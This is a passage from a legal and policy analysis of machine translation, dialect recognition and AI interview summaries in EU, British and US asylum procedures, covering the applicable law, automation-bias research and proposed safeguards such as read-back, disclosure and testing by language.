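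The draft's examples do not include live machine interpreting. The closest is the translation of a transcript after the interview, but an error in live interpreting can also change what the official asks next. If "I hid" is interpreted as "we hid", the interviewer may ask about companions who never existed. This makes live interpreting harder to describe as mere preparation. Products that combine several functions are also harder to exempt, since the Commission would assess the whole product if its combined output influences decisions. An assistant that transcribes, translates and then flags contradictions would be high-risk, even though the first two functions might be exempt on their own.

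The BAMF usually defends DIAS by saying that it gives only a hint and a human decides. According to the draft, that would not take DIAS off the list, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

The Dutch immigration service, the IND, also concluded that its own planned tool is high-risk. It reasons that the Act classifies AI that helps asylum authorities assess eligibility as high-risk, and that the exceptions don't apply to a tool meant for preselection or indication. It doesn't explain why they don't apply, but the reason is probably that an indication determines whose origin officials accept and whose they investigate. The IND adds that it agrees with the Act's criteria and thinks officials need to understand how such a tool works and where it fails. The IND's position carries some weight because it is arguing for a stricter classification of a system it wants to use.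 DIAS does much the same job, so the BAMF would struggle to justify exempting it.

### What EU asylum law already requires

The EU's Asylum Procedure Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), has applied since 12 June 2026. Several of its rules limit what an authority can do with a language tool, though it doesn't regulate AI as such.

Authorities must provide an interpreter "able to ensure appropriate communication" for the personal interview. The text doesn't explicitly require a human interpreter, but its other conditions imply one. Governments must give preference to trained interpreters and make them aware of the main concepts of asylum law, and claimants can ask for an interpreter of a particular sex. A device can't meet these conditions in any ordinary sense. When a claim is registered and lodged, however, the authority must provide an interpreter only if it can't ensure communication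 in another way, and an official could argue that a translation app is another way. The first account of a claim is therefore less protected than the main interview, although a caseworker may later compare the two.

The authority must also audio-record the interview and write either a transcript or a factual report of its main elements. An AI summary could serve as that report, but it would then go into the file, and the claimant would have a right to see it before the decision. Claimants can normally correct mistranslations and other mistakes, with an interpreter's help if needed. If it is unclear what somebody said, the recording prevails over the written version.

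This protection has a large gap, because an authority doesn't have to ask for corrections if national law lets the claimant use the recording or a transcript of it as evidence on appeal. In those countries, a wrong date may stay in the file until after a refusal. The regulation also guarantees access to the recording only during the appeal, after the claimant has seen the written record. A claimant who can't read the language of the record, such as German or Greek, may therefore have to check it against their memory of the interview.

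The authority must have relevant documents translated where necessary, and public funds may pay for this. Claimants can pay for translations of other documents themselves, and governments may make them responsible for all translations when they apply again. The regulation sets no quality standard for translations and doesn't require certification, so an authority could use unedited machine translations. It would still have to examine the claim objectively and individually, and a claimant could argue that relying on an unchecked translation breached that duty.

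A claimant's lawyer can see the information in the file on which the decision is based, subject to exceptions such as national security. If the BAMF refuses a claim because of a man's answers about Aleppo, it could argue that the DIAS percentages only prompted the questions and weren't a basis for the decision. The better reading is that a result that shaped the interview is part of that basis, but a court might have to settle the point. The regulation separately gives claimants access to information from outside experts the authority has relied on, but that provision fits a linguist's report better than a software score.

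### Data protection and the right to a remedy

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to get a copy of the data an authority holds about them and to have errors corrected. A claimant can use it without a lawyer to ask for a voice recording, a dialect score or a machine summary. The authority normally has a month to answer, which may be longer than the time the claimant has to file an appeal.

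Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Asylum offices say their caseworkers decide, but Collado Lopez argues that heavy reliance on software can amount to automated decision-making in practice. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice similarly treated a company's credit score as an automated decision because the lender relied heavily on it. To use that argument against DIAS, a claimant would have to show how heavily caseworkers rely on its result, which the BAMF itself can't say.

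Beck's article on Verfassungsblog considers these points under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to DIAS because EU law largely governs the German asylum procedure. DIAS has a clear purpose and a legal basis in section 16 of the German Asylum Act, but Beck questions whether the processing is fair because she has doubts about the training recordings. She also objects on grounds of discrimination, because the people the BAMF is most likely to test are also those whose speech DIAS classifies least reliably. She adds that people with a stutter or lisp may also be tested, although the BAMF says it usually avoids this.

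Her third objection is that claimants know too little about DIAS to use their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. This is the most persuasive of the three because it doesn't depend on proving the software inaccurate. Even with an excellent test, a wrongly classified person would have no way to show the mistake. Collado Lopez cites a related concern from the Court of Justice, which observed in *Ligue des droits humains* that opaque automated processing can keep people from understanding the criteria and deciding whether to go to court.

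In practice, a written refusal may be complete without mentioning DIAS. Liontou, a caseworker in the Greek asylum system, argues in *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?* that written reasons exist so that claimants can understand a refusal and challenge it. She concludes that authorities should pay particular attention to whether they can explain the AI they use. Requiring the BAMF to state in each refusal whether DIAS had contradicted the claimant, and how it had handled any contradiction, would answer most of Beck's third objection.

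### Britain: general duties and a disputed opinion

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to the Home Office, and Britain has no equivalent. But judges can hold the Home Office to the ordinary duties of public bodies when it uses AI tools for summaries and country information. It must treat claimants fairly, take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know before it acts, consider all the relevant evidence, and have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

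The fullest argument that it has failed to do so is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an 84-page legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They reason that the tools write new text instead of indexing existing documents, so they can filter out a fact before the caseworker sees it. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their main conclusion, that claimants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the output, because a mistake can have such grave consequences. The barristers think this right is strongest for interview summaries, which claimants are well placed to correct.

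They are most certain about this failure to inform claimants, which they call "likely to be unlawful". On the duty of inquiry, they argue that the Home Office risks breaking the law if it hasn't properly examined the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, possible bias, and whether it could save the same time without AI. They also see a significant risk that caseworkers will overlook evidence. The published headlines also differ in certainty. Open Rights Group announced that the use of AI was likely to be unlawful, while Jackson's chambers, Doughty Street, published *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*. The opinion is advice written for a campaign group, and a court may disagree.

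The Home Office still says that caseworkers must read all the evidence and use the tools only to find information in it. If they do, a summary resembles a colleague's note, and the claimant already has the transcript on which the decision is based. If some caseworkers rely on the summary instead, they are judging claimants on a text those claimants have never seen. The legal dispute therefore depends largely on how much of the transcript caseworkers read, which the Home Office hasn't measured.

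Events since March have changed the argument about inquiry. The Home Office's checks on live summaries are evidence that it did investigate. But they found a large share unfit, which makes it harder for the department to defend continuing to use the tool without telling claimants. Its decision to stop testing the country information tool weakens its case on that tool.

The barristers point out that the Home Office hasn't published an equality impact assessment, so it can't show that it considered possible discrimination. The law requires the department to consider discrimination but not to publish an assessment. The department might be able to produce one in court, though it would need to contain real evidence. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force hadn't done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race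 or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. By that standard, the Home Office should at least have compared summaries of interviews held in different languages.

Two government policies add to these duties but don't have the force of legislation. The AI Playbook of February 2025 sets out principles for departments that use AI. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office, asked by an MP, confirmed it hadn't followed them and referred to the pilots in its explanation. Both tools reached all caseworkers after the Playbook came out, so the timing of the pilots doesn't justify failing to follow it in the rollout. The other policy is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register in which departments describe the algorithms they use. Neither asylum tool was on it in June 2026. An entry would show lawyers that a tool exists, what it does and who is responsible for it,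 but not whether a caseworker had used it in a particular case.

### The United States: interpreters and the English-language order

American rules protect the formal steps of a claim best. An interpreter whom a claimant brings to the asylum office must be a competent adult who speaks both languages. In the screening interview about fear of persecution, the officer must arrange for an interpreter if the officer and the claimant have no common language. The officer must also go over a summary of the main facts with the claimant at the end and allow corrections. In immigration court, interpreters who are not government employees must swear or affirm that they will interpret accurately. An app isn't an adult and can't take an oath, so these rules effectively exclude using one as the interpreter.

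The interpreter regulations don't cover an arrest, a conversation in detention or an officer's questions at the border. The main protection in those settings was an executive order signed by President Clinton in 2000, which told federal agencies to plan how people with limited English could use their services. President Trump revoked it in March 2025, in the order that made English the official language of the United States. The new order didn't require agencies to stop offering services in other languages, and it didn't change the interpreter regulations. But an agency that now withdraws interpreters from its informal dealings no longer has to reconcile that decision with the 2000 order.

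In guidance issued on 14 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told agencies to reduce nonessential multilingual services and encouraged the responsible use of AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate with people who speak little English. This matters most where no regulation requires an interpreter, including in many of the encounters where a claimant's words are first recorded. In health care, by contrast, the federal health department in 2024 required providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of texts critical to a patient's rights. The asylum rules have no direct counterpart. A translator must certify documents that claimants submit, but this requirement doesn't cover translations made on an officer's phone.

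A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give affected people a route to human review where appropriate. It doesn't generally require agencies to tell people that they used AI, although an earlier memorandum required notice in some cases. The rules cover the live translation service used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement because the Department of Homeland Security now classes it as high-impact. But a department's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and the memorandum doesn't give claimants a right to sue. In court, claimants have a statutory right to examine the evidence against them. That would normally cover an officer's written notes, but the notes may not mention that the officer used machine translation on a phone.

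### Duties by tool

These positions are as of December 2026 and do not cover the general right to request one's own data or the duty, in all three systems, to give a fair hearing.

| Tool and place | Duty to test | Duty to tell the claimant | Duty to disclose the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation of documents, EU | No specific duty if the tool is exempt as preparatory | No specific duty | To the claimant's lawyer, if the decision rests on it |
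| Machine interpreting, EU | Unclear; the draft guidelines give no example | Possibly, since August 2026, unless the use of AI is obvious | Written interview record before the decision, audio on appeal |
| Machine interpreting outside formal interviews, US | Yes, by government policy, if high-impact and not waived | No general duty | Only as evidence, if the government relies on the notes |
| Speech recognition for interview transcripts, EU | No specific duty if exempt | Must announce the recording, but not the software | Yes, before the decision |
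| AI summary of an interview, EU | No specific duty if neutral and therefore exempt | No specific duty | Yes, if it serves as the official report; otherwise to a lawyer, if the decision rests on it |
| AI summary of an interview, Britain | Reasonable inquiry and regard to equality | Yes, according to the March 2026 opinion; the Home Office doesn't do so | Yes, according to the same opinion; the Home Office doesn't do so |
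| Automatic dialect recognition, Germany | Under the AI Act from December 2027, or by August 2030 for a system already in use | Under the AI Act from the same dates | To a lawyer, if the decision rests on it; BAMF instructions also require staff to raise contradictory results |
| Expert language analysis, EU | The AI Act doesn't apply to purely human analysis | No separate duty before the analysis | Yes, if the authority takes the expert's information into account |

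## Safeguards proposed and what each would catch

Most of the legal duties either start after 2027 or don't specify how to find language errors. Scholars of refugee law have proposed safeguards that go further, and some critics want authorities to stop using certain tools altogether. Both groups have to address the reasons authorities give for using the tools.

### What authorities hope to gain

The number of first-time asylum applicants in the EU fell from about 1.1 million in 2023 to under a million in 2024 and 669,365 in 2025, but Collado Lopez notes that procedures are still long and costly. In its January 2026 migration strategy, the EU promised digital tools that would improve the "quality, consistency and timeliness" of decisions.

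Faster decisions would help claimants too, since long waits may add to the contradictions in honest accounts. But the time savings measured so far are modest. If the British summary tool saved 23 minutes on each of the 64,426 cases awaiting a first decision at the end of 2025, it would free about 24,700 hours, roughly a year's work for 15 caseworkers. Time staff spent correcting bad summaries, or defending the resulting refusals on appeal, would reduce that saving.

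The consistency argument is stronger, because human decisions vary widely. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, describe Canadian adjudicators who accepted nearly every claim they heard and others who refused every one. One adjudicator heard two members of the same family a few hours apart, on the same evidence, and reached opposite conclusions. Software can reduce this variation, but it can also be consistently wrong. A dialect recogniser with no model of Sudanese Arabic will misjudge Sudanese claimants in every office that uses it.

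Language evidence can also help people who fled without papers. About four in five DIAS reports in the first half of 2023 supported the claimant's stated origin, and this may be the only supporting evidence someone without a passport has. Abolishing the test would prevent reports that wrongly contradict claimants, but it would also remove this support.

### Proposals from refugee law

Evans Cameron and her co-authors argue that AI could reduce wrongful refusals by showing officials how little they know. A well-designed prediction includes a measure of its uncertainty, and predictions about refugees would be very uncertain because nobody learns what would have happened to most claimants. Seeing this uncertainty might make officials less confident when they disbelieve a claimant.

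Under present law, however, that would hurt claimants, because they bear the burden of proof. In Canada a claimant needs to show only "more than a mere possibility" of persecution, but must first prove that each supporting fact is more likely than not to be true. Suppose a woman convinces the tribunal that her former husband will find her and try to kill her, but there is hardly any evidence on whether the police would protect her. She loses, because she can't prove that they wouldn't. Under the rule Evans Cameron and colleagues propose, the official would compare her explanation with the most convincing alternative and accept hers unless the alternative was decidedly more persuasive, so she would win if both were equally uncertain.

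The same rule would suit translation disputes, where a contradiction may arise because the claimant changed her story or because the software mistranslated a word. If the evidence can't show which happened, the official would not hold the contradiction against her.

Evans Cameron and colleagues list obstacles to their own plan. Parliament or the courts would first have to change the law, designers would have to find a clear way to display uncertainty, and officials would need training. Accepting more claims could also bring political pressure, more applications and a loss of public trust. Authorities have since adopted large language models, which creates another obstacle because the plan needs tools that show uncertainty. Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen point out in Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination*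 (2025) that developers generally build these models to risk an invented answer rather than indicate uncertainty.

In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?*, Kinchin and Mougouei (2022) propose changing the refugee definition that officials apply. Many courts read "well-founded fear" as requiring both that the claimant is afraid and that the danger is real, but Kinchin and Mougouei would require only the danger. Memory, trauma and an official's own bias all distort judgments of another person's fear, and software has little ability to read emotions. Software could be more useful for assessing the danger, for example by finding outdated country reports.

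They also want standard questions and formats, because accounts vary with the occasion. In the American case *Santashbekov v. Lynch*, the court observed that the asylum form leaves room for only about ten lines on an applicant's experiences, and warned against disbelieving people who give more detail at a hearing. Kinchin and Mougouei also warn that once software can corroborate facts easily, officials may start to expect corroboration and see claimants without it as dishonest. Dropping the fear requirement would leave claimants with one less thing to convey through an interpreter, but a mistranslated date would do as much harm as before.

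*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) focuses on the gap between tools that decide and tools that only assist. It calls a machine's output "automated evidence" when an authority uses it to prove a fact that matters to the decision. The main example is Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two sisters whom Canada recognised as Somali refugees. Two years later the tribunal withdrew their status, mainly because facial recognition software had matched them to photographs of Kenyan citizens who had entered on study permits. The ordinary rules of evidence would have helped the sisters, because they let a person see the evidence, comment on it and have it assessed individually. A rule against fully automated decisions would not have helped, because people made the decision.

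This approach has an advantage over the AI Act because it applies now and doesn't depend on how a developer classifies a product. It works well for a DIAS report. It should also cover a machine-translated statement that an official compares with the interview record, though Palmiotto doesn't discuss that case. It works less well if the authority says the software only suggested what to ask.

In *Rethinking the Notion of the File* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Herwig Hofmann argues that the case file should list everything that influenced the decision or could have done so, including the data that went into a system, its settings, and the information it kept and discarded, all in a form people can read. He expects explanations of how a model works to become less and less useful for reviewing individual cases, while a record of the steps will stay useful. For a translated interview, the file would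 include the audio, the English output, the name and version of the software, and the language setting. A lawyer could then see that the software had been set to Arabic for a Pashto speaker, without needing to know how the model works.

Much of this work comes from the AFAR project on algorithmic fairness for asylum seekers and refugees, which Cathryn Costello and Derya Ozkul designed. Costello and Đuković explain in Verfassungsblog's *Introduction to the Symposium on Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees* (2025) that the project used a broad idea of fairness, covering both fair procedure and how benefits and burdens are shared. The researchers found official and commercial secrecy a serious obstacle and regret that they gave computer scientists no formal role.

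### Ban or regulate

Open Rights Group opposes any use of large language models in British asylum decisions. In a January 2026 briefing, it argued that a summary has to omit and select, and that suppliers update models in ways the Home Office may not notice or control. It would rather the money went to more caseworkers and better training. The Home Office could answer that human notes also omit and select, and that it can retest a model after each update. That answer depends on how good the tests are, and the Home Office has already stopped testing its country information tool.

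Another critic, EuroMeSCo, would ban systems that undermine individual assessment, the right to an effective remedy or the rule against returning people to danger. It would require independent assessments of how other high-risk tools affect fundamental rights, and training for caseworkers in weighing the tools' output. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because a summary tool that may be harmless when the caseworker reads the whole transcript may undermine individual assessment when the caseworker doesn't.

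A workable dividing line between tools to ban and tools to allow with other safeguards is whether anybody can check the output. Hertz and her co-authors object that software for predicting who is a refugee has no "ground truth", or reliable set of correct answers to compare it with, because human decisions are too arbitrary to serve as one. Lie detection is worse, since Palmiotto notes that there is no evidence that the method used in iBorderCtrl is scientifically sound. Hungary, Latvia and Greece tried this system between 2016 and 2019. An animated figure questioned travellers while software analysed their facial movements and gave the border guard a score out of 100. Telling travellers about the score, or letting them see it, would not make it meaningful, so a ban is the right response.

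Translation is different, because two people who know both languages can usually agree whether "we" is a mistranslation. That makes the case for regulating it stronger than the case for banning it. A ban on official use also wouldn't affect the apps that claimants use because they can't afford a translator. Dialect recognition falls somewhere between, because where someone grew up is a matter of fact but the authority seldom finds it out.

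Rules can sometimes stop a bad practice. In 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court struck down the routine extraction of data from asylum seekers' phones. But Chatham House's *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era* (2022) expresses doubt that governments can adopt AI in asylum and still meet their human rights obligations. Verfassungsblog's *Afterword* (2025) to the AFAR symposium raises the question of how the AI Act can promote fairness when the law itself creates secrecy. Đuković's *Algorithmic Risk in EU Migration and Asylum Governance* (2025) describes tools that now shape life-changing decisions with limited transparency and uneven safeguards. These concerns are good reasons to judge a regulated tool by what claimants actually receive.

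### Whether "a human decides" is a safeguard

Authorities usually answer concerns about errors by saying that a person makes the decision. Until 2020 Britain's Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality, and officials examined applicants rated as risky more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool, the department gave a similar answer, saying that the tool allocated applications and did not decide them, but it dropped the tool before the case reached court.

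The Home Office accused tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test because voice recognition software had indicated fraud. It cancelled visas, and some students were detained or deported. According to Palmiotto, audits and expert opinion later showed that the system made many errors. Officials could reject its results, but that did not protect those students.

Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people use automated advice, though apparently not with asylum caseworkers. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had student volunteers carry out a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that announced events needing a response. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, these volunteers responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for volunteers without the aid.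 Students in a simulator differ greatly from caseworkers reviewing a file, but the failure resembles a caseworker missing an important answer that a summary left out. In both cases the information is available, but people check less carefully when they expect the machine to flag it.

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on public decisions in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that could contradict it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with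 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and it found no effect of stereotypes.

The third experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped push thousands of Dutch families into debt. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert. If so, training with real examples of failure might help caseworkers, although nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

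The Dutch results are evidence against the idea that officials trust machines blindly, but they don't show that human review works. An official who gives a dialect score as much weight as a linguist's report is making a mistake if the software is less accurate. Time pressure may make the problem worse. The Heinrich Böll Foundation cites studies in which hurried people relied more on AI, and British caseworkers say their managers care most about quantity.

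An authority could run a simple test of whether summaries lead caseworkers to overlook evidence. It could give caseworkers the same transcripts with an accurate summary, a summary that omits one decisive answer, or no summary, and count how many mention that answer in their decisions.

Even an alert caseworker needs something to check the output against. European data protection guidelines require the person reviewing an automated result to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result. A caseworker who reads only English has the authority but not the competence to correct a translation, so it needs a reviewer who knows both languages.

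### Nine safeguards and their limits

The costs below are rough estimates. They use the prices and testing times from earlier sections and assume that an interpreter reads aloud at 150 words a minute.

| Safeguard | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the claimant | Errors that a claimant or lawyer would look for if they knew about the tool | Errors that nobody available can recognise | A few lines in a letter |
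| Access to output and recording | Gaps in a summary, wrong words in an interview record | Errors in speech that nobody recorded | Storage, plus at least two hours for a bilingual person to hear a two-hour interview |
| Read-back and correction | Wrong people, dates, numbers and negatives, while the claimant is present | Distinctions that the claimant's language doesn't make, mistakes a tired claimant lets pass | About an hour for a whole interview, ten minutes for the main facts |
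| Qualified human translator for evidence | Fluent mistranslations | The translator's own errors | At least $40 for a 2,000-word statement, and often days of waiting |
| No adverse finding on a machine result alone | Refusals that rest only on a dialect score or a machine-made contradiction | Results that make an official more suspicious without appearing in the reasons | Further enquiries, about £250 if they include an expert language analysis |
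| Testing by language | A tool that works in Spanish and fails in Tigrinya | Single errors by a tool that passed | About 30 hours of reviewers' time per language for a basic test, repeated after updates |
| Independent audit | Badly chosen samples, results the authority would rather not publish | Cases outside the sample, facts missing from the records | The same hours again, plus the auditor's fee |
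| Counter-expert at public cost | Weak origin reports and translations that a claimant can't afford to dispute | Errors nobody suspects, languages with no available expert | From about £250 a report |
| Language doubts resolved for the claimant | Errors that nobody can prove because the original is lost | Errors that never raise a doubt | Little staff time, but some false accounts will pass |

Telling claimants that a tool was used costs almost nothing. It catches no errors by itself, but several other safeguards depend on it, because claimants won't ask for the output of a tool they have never heard of. Deirdre Curtin and Ludivine Stewart argue on Verfassungsblog that migration governance has a culture of withholding information and that new technology makes it worse. Notice could encourage baseless complaints, but an authority could limit these by sending the output with the notice, so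 that claimants can point to a particular line.

Read-back is the most useful safeguard for the time it takes, provided the interpreter covers only the main facts, because few people will listen closely to another hour of their own answers after two hours of questions.

The EU's Court of Justice supports the rule against relying on a machine result alone. In its case law on the automated screening of air passengers, the court required a person to re-examine each match individually before an authority acts on it to the passenger's disadvantage, and told governments to provide enough staff to do so. The Dutch immigration service's advice on dialect software applies the same idea to asylum. The rule's weakness is that an official can nearly always find a second reason. Hofmann's fuller file would help, since a judge could see whether the suspicion began with the software.

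*Climbing a Wall*, a study of litigation against automated systems, reports that organisations without technical expertise have to bring in outside technologists, and that the barriers they face can keep them from ever reaching court. Publicly funded experts would lower one of those barriers, and the sums needn't be large. Germany ran 2,942 DIAS tests in 2025. If 19 per cent contradicted the claimant, as in early 2023, about 560 people would have needed a counter-report. At the old British price of £250 each, the reports would have cost about £140,000, perhaps a fifth of what the BAMF spends on the software in a year. Good reports would probably cost more, and qualified linguists would still be hard to find.

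Resolving language doubts in the claimant's favour means missing some false statements, because some claimants do change their stories. Suppose 30 apparent contradictions cannot be settled because no recording survives. If 20 came from translation errors and 10 from false statements, the rule would protect 20 truthful claimants and miss 10 false statements. The rule is useful even where it is seldom needed, because it gives the authority a reason to keep better recordings by making it bear the consequences of losing the evidence.

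Hertz and her co-authors suggest using AI itself to find errors. A multilingual tool could compare the original with the English and flag possible mistranslations for a person to check. It would share some weaknesses with the software it was checking, so text it didn't flag could still contain errors, but a false alarm would take only a few minutes to check. They also suggest software that presents an explanation for each possible outcome, so that the official has to consider the outcome they were inclined to reject. If there were a contradiction, the software could show "the claimant changed her account" beside "the translation changed the subject". Costello and Đuković doubt that governments will pay for such tools in the present political climate. Charities or legal aid bodies might fund them instead.

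### One pronoun, with and without the safeguards

Suppose a Pashto speaker dictates her statement into an app. She says she hid in a cellar, but the app translates this as "we hid". She can't read the English translation, and the app keeps no audio.

Without any safeguards, the caseworker compares the statement with the claimant's interview, in which she says she was alone, and refuses the claim because they contradict each other. Her lawyer has two English sentences but not the original text. On appeal she repeats that nobody was with her, but the judge has already taken this as the later version of a changing account.

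With the safeguards, a telephone interpreter reads the statement back to the applicant before she files it. She hears "we" and corrects it to "I", which takes a minute. If she is too tired to notice, the error stays in the statement, but the file notes that software translated it and includes the recording that the rules now require. The caseworker asks an open question, "Who was in the cellar?", and after hearing the answer has a qualified interpreter listen to that part of the recording. The interpreter hears "I", which resolves the contradiction.

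The caseworker may notice the difference only when writing the decision. The rule against adverse findings based on machine output requires him to have the passage checked before relying on it. If the recording is damaged, nobody can settle what she said, and he has to leave the contradiction out of his reasons. If he counts it against her anyway, her lawyer can show the judge that the only evidence of a contradiction is unchecked machine output, and can ask for a publicly funded translator.

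Invented numbers illustrate the combined effect. Out of 100 such errors, read-back might catch 70. An open question and a check of the recording at the interview might catch 15 of the remaining 30, and a translator's check before the decision might catch 10 of the last 15, leaving five. Without a recording, the later checks would be impossible, and the rule about doubt would be the only safeguard against all 30 errors that read-back missed.

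That rule would not help if the caseworker never mentioned the cellar. He might find her less believable after reading "we" and refuse the claim because her route through Iran seems implausible. The refusal letter would then contain no language error to correct.
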